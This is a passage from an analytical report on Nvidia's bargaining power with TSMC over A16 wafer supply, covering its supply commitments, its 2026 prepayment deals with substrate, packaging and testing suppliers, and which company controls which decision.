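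Huang was presumably among the customers whose pressure contributed to TSMC's higher spending plan in July, but Wei's answer doesn't show how much influence Nvidia had compared with Apple, AMD or the cloud companies.

Nvidia wants more wafers for itself, but a general surplus would also supply its rivals. In March, Stratechery asked Huang whether Nvidia benefited most from scarcity, since it had already secured its supplies. Huang didn't dispute the idea, and replied that Nvidia was the largest company in the field and had planned well.

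Huang has also defended TSMC's price rises. According to DigiTimes, he has repeatedly said that TSMC's advanced processes and services are difficult to provide and highly valuable. Such praise is easy for Nvidia to give, and it may help Nvidia keep the goodwill of TSMC, which allocates its wafers.

By June, Nvidia had obtained much more supply. Huang told reporters that Nvidia had raised its capacity "by 2x for the second half" of 2026, according to Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026). He added that capacity was still tight throughout the supply chain.

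But Nvidia couldn't get all the supply it wanted. In August it forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, and called the outlook "supply-constrained", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. It raised the forecast in November. Memory or packaging may have been a tighter limit than wafers, but Nvidia would not have had to forecast this way if it could order its suppliers to expand.

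### Supply commitments and prepayments

A supply commitment is a promise to buy goods or pay for capacity in the future. The buyer doesn't pay most of the money until the supplier delivers. With a prepayment, Nvidia pays part in advance, and the supplier can use that money to buy machines.

| Date | Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| End of April 2026 | $119 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $279 billion |
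| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first two figures come from Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings*, which compares Nvidia's filings, and the third comes from secwatch.observer. The total more than tripled in six months. At the latest quarter's rate of spending, $390 billion would cover more than three years of Nvidia's product costs, though a shorter period if sales keep growing.

Much of this money is not for TSMC. According to Hudson Labs, the July commitments covered data-centre infrastructure, memory and manufacturing facilities for current and future products. Memory alone accounts for $160 billion, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. If the July total includes all of that, at most $119 billion was left for everything else, including wafers and packaging. Nvidia doesn't publish figures for its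 commitments to TSMC or for the A16 portion.

Nvidia can make such promises because its own customers plan far ahead. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million GPUs between that quarter and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028. It also expected the five largest cloud companies to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If those companies cut their plans, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers.

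Nvidia's prepayments were much smaller than its commitments until recently. *Wiki/Primary documents*, a set of notes on Nvidia's filings, lists $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements in October 2025, down from $5.0 billion that January. Even if Nvidia had paid all of the $7.3 billion in advance payments that TSMC held in June 2026, that would have been less than 3% of Nvidia's July commitments.

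A prepayment can persuade a supplier to build more capacity. In the earlier example, TSMC stands to gain $15,000 or lose $10,000 on an extra wafer, so it needs at least a 40% chance of a sale. If Nvidia pays a non-refundable deposit of $5,000 towards the price, TSMC's possible loss falls to $5,000 and it needs only a 25% chance. A $10,000 deposit would cover the whole possible loss. Nvidia would earn $170,000 from the wafer after paying TSMC's full price, so even the larger deposit is worthwhile if Nvidia has at least about a 6% chance of needing the wafer.

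### The October 2026 deals

Nvidia has begun doing this on a large scale with other suppliers. On 21 October, it announced agreements with six companies that make substrates, package or test chips, or build optical parts. At Nvidia's conference in Berlin, Huang said that capacity was the bottleneck, according to 张, in *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍*, which gives most of the terms:

| Supplier | What it will expand | Nvidia's money | Target |
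|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Substrates in Japan | Multibillion-dollar prepayment | Three times the plant's present capacity, with the increase starting in early 2028 |
| Unimicron | Substrates in Taiwan | Capacity reservation, amount not published | First new capacity in the second quarter of 2027, full output by mid-2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates in South Korea | Amount not published | Some capacity at once, more from upgraded and new plants |
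| Amkor | Interposer wafers in South Korea | About $1.5 billion agreement, including a prepayment | More than four times present capacity by the end of 2028 |
| KYEC | Chip testing in the United States | $1.1 billion prepayment | Volume production from April 2027 |
| SPIL | Optical engines in Taiwan | Amount not published | 15 times present capacity by mid-2027, then double that by the end of 2028 |

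The Amkor amount is an estimate. Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026) describes a July agreement, and Nvidia says the July and October agreements total nearly $3 billion. *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the July agreement also included a prepayment for capacity in the United States.

The three substrate deals should raise Nvidia's supply to 2.5 times its present level over three years. Nvidia also expects its total testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027, partly through a site in Singapore.

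In November, Nvidia added multibillion-dollar funding for SPIL to build packaging lines in Taiwan. The lines include assembly, testing and interposer manufacturing, and will increase the capacity SPIL reserves for Nvidia by mid-2029. SPIL can make interposers without a 2nm factory because interposers mostly carry wiring.

*AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that AMD has also invested in its suppliers' capacity. If Nvidia reserves most of the new substrates, a rival could have wafers from TSMC and still be unable to finish its chips. TSMC prefers to supply customers who can use what they order, so Nvidia's control of other parts could even help it get more wafers. That is an inference, and no report describes TSMC making such a decision.

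### Why the same money can't secure A16 wafers

张 expects the October deals to ease the shortage of AI hardware substantially in 2027 and 2028. The deals could ease shortages of substrates, testing and packaging, but none of the six companies can make an A16 die.

Nvidia could afford A16 capacity. If capacity costs $10,000 per wafer, as in the earlier example, and the equipment lasts five years, enough capacity for 1,000 wafers a month would cost $600 million. Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on share buybacks and dividends in the quarter to October 2026, which on these assumptions would have paid for capacity for 47,000 wafers a month. TSMC was reportedly aiming for 120,000 a month across its 2nm process by the end of the year.

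Time is the harder problem. KYEC can open a testing site six months after announcing it, and Unimicron can start supplying extra substrates in less than a year. A TSMC factory takes several years to build, so one that Nvidia paid for in October 2026 would probably be too late for Feynman's launch. A larger payment would not make scarce lithography machines arrive much sooner.

TSMC also has less reason to accept Nvidia's terms. KYEC and Amkor are much smaller, and a billion dollars in advance can enable them to build a new plant, whereas TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion of its own money in 2026. If TSMC reserved a factory for Nvidia, it would lose the freedom to move wafers among customers, and Apple and AMD might trust it less. Nvidia can divide its substrate orders among four competing suppliers, but only TSMC makes A16.

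The deals could even make Nvidia more dependent on TSMC. Substrates and testing slots are useless to Nvidia without dies, so the more of them it reserves, the more it loses if TSMC doesn't deliver the wafers. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes Nvidia as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. Nvidia has the least control over the stage where TSMC makes the advanced wafers.

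The spending does help Nvidia in one way, by making its forecasts more credible to TSMC. TSMC does not fully trust its customers' forecasts, but a customer that has paid billions for substrates and testing has given better evidence of demand, because it would lose that money if the demand turned out not to be real.

### Which decisions each company controls

| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
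| Price of a wafer | Mostly TSMC, while capacity is short |
| How many A16 wafers Nvidia gets beyond its bookings | TSMC |
| How much capacity to build | TSMC, influenced by Nvidia and other large customers |
| Which process each Feynman die uses | Nvidia, among those with enough capacity |
| Price of an accelerator | Nvidia |
| Who supplies substrates and testing | Mostly Nvidia |
| How well A16 works for large GPUs | Both |
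| When Feynman ships, and in what numbers | Both, along with memory makers and other suppliers |

Nvidia has the most influence over TSMC before TSMC orders its machines, when a large customer's plans can determine whether a factory or a special production line is worth building. After that, TSMC has a fixed number of wafers to divide among its customers, and Nvidia has a nearly finished design that no other foundry can make. By March 2026, most of the time to influence TSMC's investment for Feynman's first year had passed. Orders and deposits Nvidia offers now are more likely to affect later Feynman production and the generation after it.
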